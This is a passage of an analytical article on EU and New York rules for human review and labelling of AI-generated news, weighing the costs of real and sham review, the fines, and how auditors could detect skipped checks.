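Whether these rules lead to real checks depends heavily on who can find out when a check was skipped. In the EU, an article without a label looks the same whether an editor reviewed it for an hour or ten seconds. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but a reader has little evidence unless the publisher leaves in an obvious trace, such as a chatbot's opening sentence. Politico's journalists could object much more easily because they knew that nobody in their newsroom was reviewing the tools' output.

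Publishers can also save money by only pretending to review. Suppose a small European publisher with a turnover of €2 million releases 10,000 AI-written articles a year. Checking them properly costs €15 each, or €150,000. Paying someone €20 an hour to glance at each one for ten seconds costs about €560. The largest fine is 3% of turnover, or €60,000, so the publisher would save money by glancing even if it were certain to be fined once. This leaves out the errors that proper checks would prevent, but many of those would harm other people more than the publisher.

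The publisher can also be honest and label the articles. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance of the full fine, approving articles at a glance has an expected cost of about €6,600. It will then prefer labels only if they cost less than about 66 cents an article in lost readers. The rule will therefore work best where readers don't much mind labels, but publishers there will also have little reason to check articles, since they can label them instead.

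New York's penalties could be much heavier for a publisher like this. If a court counted each unlabelled article as a separate offence, the penalties for 10,000 articles could reach nearly $50 million. The bill's wording is unclear on this point.

A well-meaning publisher may still break its own rules. Ars Technica, which often reports on the dangers of relying too much on AI, admitted that its work contained quotations fabricated by AI. It had also broken its policy of telling readers when it used such tools. An honest review can fail too, because people miss errors even when they look for them. The EU's definition covers what reviewers do and know, but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

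The European rule has been in force for only four months, and nobody has yet measured whether it changed how carefully editors read. At publishers that release thousands of cheap articles, it seems more likely to produce labels and quick approvals than thorough checks. It may help editors at newspapers that already check their stories resist pressure to stop.

Regulators and unions could use records that publishers can easily keep to check whether reviewers are reading the drafts they approve. Dividing the reviewers' working hours in a day by the number of articles they approved gives the maximum average time they could have spent on each one. The number of corrections is even more useful. If 2% of drafts contain an error that matters and reviewers catch 70% of them, they should correct about 70 drafts in every 5,000. If the records show 5,000 approvals and no corrections, either the software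 makes far fewer errors than expected or nobody is reading the drafts. An auditor could find out which by planting a few errors and checking whether reviewers correct them.
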